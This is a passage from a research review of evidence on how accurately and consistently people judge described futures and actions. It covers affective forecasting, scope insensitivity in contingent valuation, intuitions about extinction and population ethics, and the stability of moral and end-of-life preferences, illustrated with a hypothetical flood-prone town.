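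The experiments by Levine and colleagues are better evidence than either side's averages, because they changed the question while keeping the event the same. They are good evidence that misreading the question inflates the impact bias. But both sides accept that people overestimate how much events will change their general mood, and that error matters more for the town, because residents will spend most of their time not thinking about the meadow. If a resident misreads "How happy would you be in this town?" as "How happy would you be about the meadow?", her rating will be too extreme as a guide to daily life, whether the fault lies with her or with the questionnaire.

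### Getting the order right and the size wrong

Like repeated ratings, forecasts of feelings can be in the right order but at the wrong level. Absolute accuracy is how close the forecasts are to the actual feelings, and relative accuracy is how well the two correlate. If the resident expects three versions of the town to give her 90, 70 and 50 points of happiness, and they would actually give her 60, 55 and 50, her relative accuracy is perfect. But she expects a 40-point difference between the best and worst versions, when the actual difference is 10 points.

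Samuel Gosling and Michael Mathieu used this distinction to defend forecasters in 2012. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, they reanalysed the raw data from earlier studies and concluded that people were "not as hopeless" as the literature suggested. Levine and colleagues report that the reanalysis found an average correlation of 0.28 between forecasts and later feelings, across 16 studies. That is better than guessing, but it means the forecasts account for only about 8% of the variation in later feelings.

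A group's forecasts can also be right on average while its members' individual forecasts match their feelings only loosely. In the exam study, students who did worse than expected had predicted a happiness rating of 4.3 for their grade and reported 4.0. Yet across all the students who answered that question, the correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.31. Levine and colleagues attribute this partly to the design, because students made one forecast for any grade "lower than expected", whether they narrowly missed their target or failed.

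Most of these studies concern unusual events, but *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (Moeck, Grewal and colleagues, 2026) followed 209 people in Australia through an ordinary week. Before the week began, participants predicted how they would feel over the whole week. Nine times a day, at unpredictable moments, an app asked them how they felt right then. Each evening they predicted their feelings for the next day and then rated the day just ending. The ratings covered pleasant feelings such as "relaxed" and "excited" and unpleasant ones such as "sad" and "anxious", from 0 to 100. The table shows how far the average forecast was above (+) or below (−) what people reported.

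| Forecast | Against ratings in the moment | Against ratings looking back |
|---|---|---|
| Positive feelings, next day | +3.3 | +2.1 |
| Negative feelings, next day | +5.7 | −0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Positive feelings, next week | +3.3 | −2.2 (no clear difference) |
| Negative feelings, next week | +16.0 | +8.1 |

The weekly forecasts of bad feelings were almost three times worse than the daily ones, but the time span wasn't the only difference between them. People made the weekly forecast once, in a long opening questionnaire, before they had begun tracking their moods. They made the daily forecasts every evening, after up to nine reminders of how they had felt that day. The weekly forecast also covered four emotions instead of eight, although matching the lists didn't change the results. Practice may explain some of the difference in accuracy, but the study can't show how much.

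People also appeared to overestimate their negative feelings for the next day when their forecasts were compared with ratings made in the moment, but the forecasts looked accurate when compared with a summary made that evening. Moeck and colleagues suggest that forecasts and summaries agree better because both draw on memory. So even if the town could reach the residents of 2060, their answers might depend on whether it prompted them during the day or asked them each night.

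To assess relative accuracy, the researchers separated differences between people from changes within one person. People who forecast 10 points more negative feeling than others tended to have days about 8 points worse. But when a person forecast a day 10 points worse than their own usual, it turned out only about 2.5 points worse. The figures for positive feelings were similar. People evidently know whether they are cheerful or gloomy by temperament, but know much less about which of their days will be bad, which is the kind of knowledge a resident needs to compare two futures.

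People may do better when they have something definite to predict. In a second study, 69 people named the event they were least looking forward to each morning and rated how they expected it to feel on a scale from 1 to 5. At night, they rated how it had felt. When someone expected an event to feel one point more negative than their usual dreaded event, it felt about half a point more negative. On average, people overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 points and underestimated their positive ones by 0.15. These events were familiar annoyances a few hours away, which should make them easier to predict than life in 2060.

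According to *The hedonic expectancy gap*, experience doesn't reliably correct people's errors in predicting how they will feel, partly because they may remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were.

### Experiences that nobody can imagine beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences pose a more serious problem than exaggeration. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (Mathony and Messerli, 2022) reconstructs her argument. Paul thinks that to make a big choice authentically, a person imagines each possible future from the inside, judges how valuable it would be to live it, and picks the option with the highest expected value. She argues that this method fails for the choice to become a parent, for two reasons. Nobody can know what parenthood is like until it happens, so the person has nothing to base the imagined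 version on. Parenthood also changes what people care about, so even a value assigned correctly today may differ from the one the person would assign as a parent. Paul calls such experiences transformative. In the notation of the last section, the person has a p̂ for the outcome but no v̂.

If Paul is right, described futures would be hardest to judge when they differ most from the present. Anyone who has walked through a flood meadow knows roughly what one is like. An account of 2060 in which the whole town lives on floating platforms would be closer to the kind of case Paul describes.

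Mathony and Messerli reasoned that if people can't imagine what transformative experiences will be like, they should be especially bad at predicting how happy they will be afterward. They sorted the 84 studies that Levine and colleagues had collected into transformative and other experiences, and dropped those that didn't measure happiness or didn't fit either category. This left four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 of other experiences, with 4,104. The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for the others, and the two were statistically equivalent.

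That result is weaker than it looks. The test treated thousands of individual participants as the sample, which made the margin of error very small, but the comparison depends on only four studies. Effects in the original collection ranged from −0.58 to 2.15, so four different studies could easily have given a different result. Being no worse than others also still means being wrong by a sizeable amount.

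Paul also replies that a woman might correctly predict her happiness as a mother by looking at her sisters, without any idea what motherhood feels like, and no forecasting study could refute this. Mathony and Messerli think forecasters probably do imagine how an experience would feel, but concede that they lack the data to rule out the alternative. An accurate forecast also wouldn't tell her whether to choose by the preferences she has now or those she would acquire. The town faces the same difficulty in choosing a benchmark for the accounts of 2060.

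### When healthy people judge illness

To set priorities by how bad a condition is to live with, health services can ask people who have it or people who can only imagine it. *Surprisingness and Occupational Engagement Influence Affective Forecasting in Career-Relevant Contexts* cites converging evidence that healthy people overestimate the emotional harm of poor health, compared with patients. Riis and colleagues (2005), whose study is among the 84 in the meta-analysis, sampled the moods of kidney dialysis patients and healthy people during daily life. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, although healthy people expected them to be.

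Bad forecasting is the obvious explanation. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* gives serious illness as an example of focalism, in which people picture the fear and suffering and forget about treatment, friends and a career they enjoy. They may also fail to foresee how much they would adapt. If bad forecasting is the full explanation, patients are the better judges and a health service should listen to them.

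But patients and healthy people may use the scale differently. A patient who rates her life a 7 may mean that it is good for someone on dialysis, in which case part of the gap between the two groups' ratings comes from how they use the scale. Asking about mood in the moment reduces the role of memory, but it doesn't guarantee that a 7 means the same to everyone. Healthy people may also be rating the shock of becoming ill, while patients are describing what it is like to have been ill for years.

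Some patients may have changed what they value. A runner who can no longer run might come to care more about music, and then her low rating before the illness and her high rating after it could both be correct by the standards she held at the time. She might also be as cheerful as her neighbours and still give up a great deal to be cured. Happiness ratings alone can't settle which group a health service should believe. (Whether patients would make the same treatment choice if asked twice is a separate question of stability.)

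### Feelings, societies and choices

Almost all of this research concerns how people predict their own feelings, which is different from judging the worth of a society. Levine and colleagues point out that, years after a child's death, parents' general mood may differ little from what it was before, yet nobody would tell them that the loss was unimportant. Similarly, the residents of a flooded town might regain their usual spirits within a few years, but the flood would still have been a disaster. A reader of the accounts of 2060 may also care whether the town treats its poorer streets fairly, or what happens to the river's wildlife. She could judge those things well even if she predicted her own mood badly, and the studies of elections and exam grades don't test how well she judges them.

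These errors don't give ratings of actions an advantage over ratings of futures, because people use the same forecasts when they decide what to do. In *Using emotion to guide decisions* (Carlson, Levine and colleagues, 2023), people reported relying on predicted feelings to rank medical training programmes, apply to universities, vote and decide whether to travel during the pandemic. They said they relied more on how intense a feeling would be, which they also predicted best, than on how often they would have it or how long it would last. The 178 medical students in the study showed no clear bias in predicting how intensely happy their training placement would make them, but they overestimated how much of the day they would spend in a happy mood. A local resident who votes for the levee because she expects to feel safe behind it has to predict both how she will feel and what the river will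 do.

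## Valuing the size and content of a described future

A resident can set her own mood aside and ask how good each version of 2060 would be for everyone. She then has to weigh quantities, such as how many people live safely or how much wildlife survives. Economists have tested this ability mainly through contingent valuation, which uses surveys in which people state how much they would pay for something that isn't sold on any market, like a clean lake. People who would pay hardly more for ten clean lakes than for one show scope insensitivity, which means they value a large outcome little more than a much smaller one of the same kind.

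### The price of 200,000 birds

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Exxon expected officials to use contingent valuation to price the damage, including the loss to people who would never see the coast, so it hired researchers to examine the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, asked people in shopping malls what they would pay for nets over waste-oil ponds where migrating birds were dying. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and another 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively.

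So the price rose by a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold. Exxon had an interest in that result, because a method that gives similar values for small and large spills is a poor basis for a damages claim. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, later wrote that the company didn't pressure the team, though they kept their questions simple partly because they might have to explain the answers to a jury.

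The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had already suggested in 1986 that such surveys would be insensitive to quantity. In 1999 he, Ilana Ritov and David Schkade argued that people asked about a large number of birds picture a typical one, perhaps struggling in oil, and that the amount they say they would pay reflects how strongly they feel about that image, which is much the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. Similarly, people who read an account of 2060 that mentions 300 flooded homes may picture a single family on a staircase.

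Economists measure the response to quantity with the scope elasticity, the percentage change in value for each 1% change in quantity. When a survey covers only two quantities, they usually compute it around the midpoints:

elasticity = (change in value ÷ average value) / (change in quantity ÷ average quantity)

Suppose someone would pay £10 to protect 20% of a forest. The elasticity determines what she would pay to protect 50%:

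| Elasticity | Value of protecting 20% | Value of protecting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £10 | £10.90 |
| 0.6 | £10 | £16.92 |
| 1 | £10 | £25.00 |

An elasticity of 1 means that value rises in proportion to the quantity being valued. Between the smallest and largest numbers of birds, the elasticity was about 0.05. Even this figure slightly overstates how much the answers varied with the number of birds, because the midpoint formula tends to give high results over wide ranges. For example, someone who paid three times as much for a hundred times as many birds would have an elasticity of about 0.5.

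### Is it a mistake?

The bird study is an extreme case. In the usual test, separate groups value different quantities, and researchers check whether the average payments differ by more than chance would explain. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, counted more than 30 such tests in reply to critics who had said there were few. Chung (2025), in *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?*, reports that a 2017 review by Burrows and colleagues found that 27 of 59 studies of things people value without using them failed the test, including 7 of the 11 on forests. Chung also cites earlier environmental studies with elasticities from 0.15 to 0.88. People often offer more for a larger quantity, but the increase is usually less than proportional.

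Some of the shortfall may be reasonable. *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (Lopes and Kipperberg, 2020) lists 13 proposed explanations. The simplest is falling marginal value, because a second lake may add less than the first. In one study the review describes, people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares of giant panda habitat, but almost nothing for each hectare beyond 200. The people pricing nets for birds also read that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population, so they may have thought all three losses were small.

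Poor surveys can also hide a real response to size. A vague description leaves respondents to guess what they would be paying for, and a small sample may miss a difference that exists. Lopes and Kipperberg examined a survey of 1,400 Norwegians about preventing an oil spill in the Lofoten islands. Each person read about one of four spill sizes. The estimated value of prevention rose steadily with size, from 1,086 kroner a year for the smallest spill to 1,869 for the largest, but only the values for the smallest and largest spills differed clearly. Between those two, the elasticity of value with respect to size was 0.27.

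Respondents were told that a spill was certain within ten years unless the government acted. Many evidently didn't believe it, because the elasticity rose to 0.41 when Lopes and Kipperberg accounted for how likely each person thought a spill was. But a different statistical method cut the original figure to 0.08. They had also dropped about a quarter of the respondents for giving reasons such as distrust of the government, which strengthened the response to size. Because one survey can be analysed in so many defensible ways, a single elasticity is weak evidence for either side.

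A response can also pass the usual test and still be far too small, since a large enough sample will detect even a trivial difference. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies that allowed them to check the size of the response. They judged it inadequate in all three, including a 2009 survey by Chapman and colleagues that had passed the usual test. They argued that falling marginal value couldn't explain the shortfall. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the criticism was invalid because the critics had misinterpreted their survey.

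Desvousges, Mathews and Train want researchers to make wider use of the adding-up test, which allows each extra part of a good to be worth less than the last. One group says how much it would pay to protect the first 20% of a forest. A second group is told that this part is already safe and says how much it would pay to protect the next 30%. A third group does the same for the full 50%. If the groups are alike and the payments are small compared with their incomes, the first two amounts should add up to roughly the third. Amounts of £10 for the first part, £9 for the next and £11 for the whole would be inconsistent. Lopes and Kipperberg note that researchers rarely run this test because it needs a more complex and costly survey.

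Economists also disagree about what elasticity is adequate. Burrows and colleagues suggested a minimum of 0.2 or 0.5, while one theoretical analysis allows any value between 0 and 1. The evidence suggests that stated values understate differences in size by an unknown amount that varies between surveys. A planner would be unwise to infer from these values that a future with ten times the wildlife is only slightly better.

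### Showing people the forest

If people neglect quantity because they can't picture it, presenting it better might help. Chung showed 246 people, mostly students in London, a nine-minute presentation about the Amazon. Some watched a video on a tablet, while others wore a virtual reality headset in a room heated to 32°C and scented with wet soil. Both versions ended with a satellite view that zoomed to show a programme protecting 20% of the forest and another protecting 50%. Participants then said what they would give to each.

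The average rose from £6.27 to £10.49 after the video and from £7.20 to £12.76 after virtual reality. Chung's adjusted elasticities, 0.576 and 0.588, did not differ significantly, so the heat and scent apparently added little. Chung concludes that good visual presentations can overcome scope insensitivity.

The experiment can't show that, because nobody in it read a plain text. Each participant also priced both programmes in turn, whereas each mall shopper saw only one number of birds. Someone who has just offered £6 for a fifth of the Amazon has a reason to offer more for half, with or without a film. To separate these effects, a researcher would need groups who read text and groups who see only one programme. Chung describes an earlier study in New Zealand that compared text and still pictures with computer-generated video. The video made people slightly more sensitive to the scale of sand-dune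 restoration, but not to the length of a seawall.

Half of Chung's participants could make binding donations and the other half answered hypothetically. For protecting 50% of the forest, the hypothetical answers after the video averaged £17.53, about five times the £3.56 average for real donations. The elasticities were much closer, at 0.64 for the hypothetical answers and 0.53 for the real donations. As with forecasts of feelings, people's answers were more accurate about the difference between two cases than about the level of either.

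### Most of these surveys ask about actions

Few of these surveys ask people to rate a future, so their results don't count directly against ratings of described futures. The mall shoppers priced nets, and the Norwegians voted for or against an annual tax increase of between 100 and 2,500 kroner to prevent a spill. Voting on a policy at a stated cost means judging a proposed action, and this format has become the dominant one for public goods, according to *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025).

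Voters therefore also have to forecast whether a plan will be delivered. Suppose a resident values a small nature reserve at £10 and a large one at £22. If she thinks the council has a 90% chance of delivering the small one and a 40% chance of delivering the large one, she should be willing to pay £9 for the first plan and £8.80 for the second. She would look insensitive to scope, even though she values the large reserve at more than double the small one. The Norwegian figures suggest that doubts like hers account for part of the insensitivity in such votes.

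Each vote also shows only whether the voter values the policy above or below the stated cost. Researchers give different people different costs and estimate the average value from how quickly support falls as the cost rises. In the 120 data sets that Whitehead and colleagues reanalysed, support rose with the cost in 22% of comparisons between neighbouring prices, perhaps because the groups were small. An average of 23% of people still voted yes at or near the highest price, so researchers have to guess how high the top values go.

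People can take numbers into account when they judge an action if the numbers are part of an explicit trade-off. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, participants considered harmful acts that would save lives. As the number of lives rose across four versions, the average probability of judging in favour of the act rose from 38% to 50%, and the probability of choosing to do it rose from 30% to 58%. Statistical tests found no difference in how strongly the number of lives affected judgments and choices. Both were about actions, so the study doesn't compare judgments of actions with judgments of outcomes.

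Scope insensitivity is no reason to prefer ratings of actions to ratings of futures. If a resident is no more troubled by 3,000 flooded homes than by 300, she will also rate a levee that would protect 3,000 homes no higher than one that would protect 300.

### How bad would extinction be?

In some experiments, people judge whole worlds without being told about a programme or its price. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead, or between 80% and 100% dead. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version of the puzzle, thought the second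 difference was much greater, because extinction also rules out everyone who might have lived later.

The table shows the share of people who agreed with Parfit among those who had given the expected ranking. The samples were 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States, divided at random among the five versions.

| What participants read | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plain descriptions of the three outcomes | 23% | 19% |
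| The same, with zebras in place of people | 44% | 35% |
| The same, with sterility in place of death | 47% | 29% (no clear difference from plain) |
| Plain descriptions and a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
| A very long and happy future unless everyone dies | 77% | 67% |

The majority who disagreed with Parfit did take quantity into account. Their answer is correct if only deaths in the catastrophe matter, because going from no deaths to 80% dead adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to everyone. They seem not to have considered the future, which the plain descriptions didn't mention. That fits the results for the zebra and sterility scenarios, which gave readers fewer immediate human deaths to think about.

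How much the answers show that people can be manipulated depends on which rows are compared. The long, happy future is a different future, so people ought to respond to it. The reminder comes closer to changing only the presentation, and it roughly doubled the share who sided with Parfit. But it also included the information that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people, which some readers may not have assumed. It was also one-sided, since it mentioned the future that extinction would take away but not the possibility that this future would be bad.

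Schubert and colleagues suggest that the unprompted answers may not be people's considered views. In both countries, people who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were more likely to agree with Parfit. This doesn't show that Parfit was right, because someone who thinks nothing is lost if happy people are never born can consider the long term carefully and still think the deaths matter most.

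The researchers also surveyed people who had named reducing such risks as their most important cause. Parfit's view won agreement from 86% of those who read the plain descriptions and 95% of those who read about the happy future. Their answers may have varied less because they had already thought the question through. But the analysis included only 65 people, and the researchers had chosen them for a commitment that usually goes with Parfit's view.

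### When the stakes change and the priorities don't

How bad people judge an outcome to be may not match what they decide to do about it. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million, which was meant to make the difference in scale obvious. Based on expected deaths alone, if a 20% risk to the city deserved top priority, so would a 0.0025% risk to eight billion people.

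The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, a large change but far smaller than the arithmetic implies. Participants then rated how to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, from −3 (strongly prioritise the other issue) to +3 (strongly prioritise preventing extinction). The average rating was 0.54 without the city question and 0.64 with it, no clear difference.

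In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by stakes changed neither the thresholds nor the priorities. It did lower people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Judgments about how to allocate resources, the ones closest to action, were harder to change. This is some evidence for Christiano's suggestion that ratings of actions may be more robust, but a judgment that doesn't change when its supposed reasons do may simply be unresponsive to them. Some changes to the question did shift priorities. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction by itself, 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority. When another sample ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind law and order.

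### Adding up happiness and suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked participants to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy and the rest extremely unhappy. The happy ones always felt as if they were falling in love, and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants who divided the moments of a single life into happy and unhappy ones gave almost the same answer.

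They may have given suffering extra weight, or just thought that torture is more intense than love. A second experiment therefore used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with very mild unhappiness and happiness at −1 and +1. If a point of suffering counts exactly as much as a point of happiness, the percentage that makes a world break even follows from the scale:

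| The happy people are | The unhappy people are | Average answer | Break-even with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| extremely happy | extremely unhappy | 72% | 50% |
| mildly happy | mildly unhappy | 65% | 50% |
| mildly happy | extremely unhappy | 82% | 99% |
| extremely happy | mildly unhappy | 62% | 1% |

Caviola and colleagues conclude that people are sensitive to intensity, and the answers do move in the right direction, but much less than the break-even point does. Between the last two rows, the break-even point drops by 98 percentage points and the average answer by 20. Taken literally, the 62% implies that a point of suffering counts about 160 times as much as a point of happiness, and the 82% implies that it counts less than a twentieth as much. No single view about suffering produces both figures. Different people answered each version, and some may not have taken "mildly" to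 mean exactly one point. Even so, this looks like scope insensitivity, in a task where people only judged described worlds and didn't have to pay for a programme or trust that it would work.

Other experiments in the series compared populations of different sizes. People favoured both higher total happiness and higher average happiness, which can conflict. Suppose ten people each have a happiness level of −80, and ten more arrive at −60. The average improves from −80 to −70, but total misery rises from 800 to 1,400 points. Participants tended to prefer additions of this kind. Their preference for the better total grew stronger when they were prompted to reflect, so the same people could judge a proposal differently if given longer to think.

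The answers may also depend on which other worlds people can choose from. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, Stijn Bruers assessed the finding that people think it good to create a happy person and about equally bad to create an unhappy one. Bruers had only weak confidence in this finding because he expects people would judge differently if the choice included other possible populations.

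According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, people asked when they would push a button to create a new world wanted, on average, about 100 happy people for each unhappy one, a far stricter ratio than three to one. People might well hold the act of creating a world to a higher standard than the world itself, because whoever pushes the button is responsible for the suffering that follows. In a small pilot study that Caviola and colleagues describe, all 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure.

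But the gap between 3 and 100 could also come from how people gave their answers. If nine out of ten people require three happy people for each unhappy one, and the tenth requires a thousand, their ratios average about 103 to 1. If the same people instead give the percentage who must be happy, nine say 75% and one says 99.9%. The average is then 77.5%, or about 3.4 to 1. An experiment that used the same scale for both questions could show whether people are stricter about the act than about the world.

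### Imagined societies and persuasive details

People care about more than happiness in a future society. In *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), 595 people across eight studies imagined the year 2050 after a change such as legal marijuana, looser abortion laws or success in limiting climate change. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, inequality, education, technology and values, and in how warm, competent and moral its people would be. Only the expected warmth and morality of the people were consistently associated with support for the change across topics.

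If the same holds in the river town, residents may judge the accounts of 2060 less by flood losses than by whether the neighbours seem kind. Kindness is a legitimate concern, but it is very hard to forecast, and a writer can very easily add it to a story. The link could also run the other way, since people who already favour a policy may imagine that it would make society kinder.

Details like these affect how likely a future seems as well as how good it seems. Two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, yet people's estimates often break this rule. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year. Another group estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. An earthquake in California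 is only one possible cause of such a flood, but the typical estimate was 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, against 2.2% for a flood from any cause.

Professional forecasters made the same error. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could notice the contradiction. An invasion gives a reason for the suspension, and people find a story easier to believe when it includes a cause.

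This makes it hard to decide how much an account of 2060 should contain. A short one leaves gaps, but each detail the planner adds could turn out false. If an account makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11%. Residents may still find the full account more believable than a two-line summary. They may also find a proposal to raise the levee more believable if it comes with a vivid story about how well it will work.

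## Whether people give the same judgment when a case is repeated or reworded

A resident who rates the same proposal or the same account of 2060 twice, and learns nothing new in between, should give it about the same rating both times. Researchers have tested whether people do this with moral dilemmas, choices about who should get a transplant, and seriously ill people's wishes for their own care. People answer easy cases the same way nearly every time but change a sizeable share of their answers to hard ones. The evidence is much less clear on whether people judge actions or states more consistently.

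### The same dilemmas a week apart

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which someone could save five lives by causing one death. Participants rated each act from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"). Six to eight days later they rated the same acts again, with the characters' names changed so that the stories would seem less familiar.

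About half the ratings (49%) changed the second time, by two points on average. Of all ratings, 14% crossed the midpoint, from approving of the killing to opposing it or the reverse. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale. More than half of participants (54%) reversed at least one of their six verdicts, so a few erratic people can't account for the reversals. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66, so if the changes were random, a single rating could not correlate above 0.81 with any benchmark.

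People sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs that these participants had. They brought 241 participants back for a third session, assuming that a reasoned change should last. Instead, people who had changed a rating once had about three times the odds of changing it again. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection barely predicted who would switch. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for about a sixth of the changed ratings. Each check is weak on its own, since someone who is still thinking may also change her mind twice, but all of them suggest that most of the changes weren't reasoned.

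Asking more abstract questions may not make people's answers more stable. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's agreement with general moral statements was about as stable as their judgments of actions in dilemmas.

Each dilemma also told participants exactly what would happen, so they only had to decide how much the deaths mattered. A resident who rates the levee has to predict its effects too, and her prediction may depend on whether it has rained all month. Tests with dilemmas don't measure the instability that comes from changing predictions.

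### Close calls

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in things like the years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting. In the larger of two experiments, participants compared 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in shuffled layouts.

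For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers worked out which patient a participant chose more often, then counted how often she made that choice. Where nearly everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. For the three pairs that divided opinion, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. That is well above the 59% expected by chance, which is how often, on average, someone who flipped a coin 20 times would match her own more frequent answer. Only five of the 52 people in the analysis made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

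Boerstler and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable when the decision was closer. They measured closeness by estimating how much weight each person gave to each feature, then using those weights to score the two patients. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the instability. On the contested pairs, people took an average of 1.4 to 4.6 seconds longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. They also had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of them.

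A much larger follow-up, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions. On average they changed between 6% and 20% of their answers, depending on the pair, and more when some features favoured one option and some the other. The researchers estimated each person's weights from other questions, so the link between close calls and unstable answers can't come from using the same answers to measure both. The rest of the 1,410 participants were left out because they gave up too soon or failed attention checks. Those who remained were probably more careful than most, so the true rate of change may be higher.

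Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple predictive model to each person's answers from each session. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the two models agreed. Some participants appeared to use fewer features over time, while others seemed to vary at random. When the researchers trained models to predict people's choices, the error rate was 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and fitted models were both unstable. A developer training such a model would also have to decide which answers to use, because someone who weighed eight features in the first week and two in the second may have worked out what matters to her or may have got bored.

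Models fitted to so few answers can make people's judgments seem to change more than they do. Boerstler and colleagues showed this by simulating participants who always followed a fixed rule. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated participant matched on only about 89% of all possible pairs of patients. The average for real people was about 80%, so roughly half of the apparent disagreement between their sessions may have come from the fitting.

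### Changing the order or the wording

In experiments published in 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that even professional philosophers' verdicts on familiar moral dilemmas depended on which dilemma they read first, about as much as other people's did. In the 2012 experiment, the order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. Philosophers in the 2015 experiment also responded differently when a programme's results were described as lives saved instead of deaths, although the numbers were equivalent. Making them pause to consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce either effect, and those who claimed expertise on the issue were no less affected.

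Describing an outcome in terms of deaths instead of lives saved changed which action people chose. A planner who wanted residents to favour the levee could reword a proposal or an account of 2060 in the same way.

Most experiments on wording show each version to a different group, so they measure the net effect but not how many individuals would change their answers. Suppose 60% of one group approve of a proposal and 50% of another group approve of it when it is worded differently. The wording might have changed the answers of anywhere from 10% of people, if all of them changed in the same direction, to 90%, if 50% would approve only of the first version and 40% only of the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers need to show both versions to the same people, and they did so for four types of wording and order effect.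 Such a test still needs a control group that reads the same version twice, because some people change their answers anyway. In the study of dilemmas, 14% of verdicts reversed within a week although only the names had changed.

Which of two actions people judge more moral can also depend on whether they see the actions separately or together, and on the form of the question. Landy, Lemli and colleagues showed this in *Moral preference reversals*, across six studies with 719 participants. A town that asked residents to score each flood proposal from 1 to 10 might therefore get a different winner than if it asked them to choose between the proposals.

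Random instability is easier to fix than the effect of wording, because averaging reduces it. With a retest correlation of 0.66 and independent errors, the average of four separate ratings would correlate at about 0.89 with the average of another four. The town could also average over many residents. Neither kind of averaging removes the effect of wording if everyone reads the same words.

### Patients who judge both treatments and states of health

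Doctors have a practical reason to ask people the same questions repeatedly. A living will records a patient's wishes for use when she can no longer express them, so it is useful only if those wishes last. Some of the questions are about proposed treatments, such as whether she would accept a ventilator. Others are about future states, such as being confined to bed or unable to recognise her family. Both kinds of question matter a great deal to the people answering, so this is the closest thing to a fair comparison between judgments of actions and judgments of futures.

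Reviews seem to disagree about how stable people's end-of-life preferences are. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies from which they could calculate the share of preferences that stayed the same. That share was above 70% in 17 of them. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 later studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their answers.

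Much of the difference could come from how changes were counted. Murali and colleagues used the highest figure when a study gave several, and they counted a patient as unstable if she changed her answer even once. Patients interviewed more often therefore had more chances to be counted as unstable. If 10% of the patients who haven't yet changed their answer do so at each new interview, 10% of all patients will have changed by the second interview and 47% by the seventh. Among the better studies in their review, each extra interview was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed.

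Murali and colleagues also compared treatment preferences with broader goals, such as living longer or staying comfortable. They found no difference in how often the two changed and concluded that neither is inherently more stable. This is relevant to whether people should judge steps or the purpose of those steps, but the evidence is limited. Ten of the studies asked only about goals, ten asked only about treatments, and one asked about both, so the comparison is mostly between different patients with different illnesses. A goal such as "live longer" is also much vaguer than a description of life in a particular condition.

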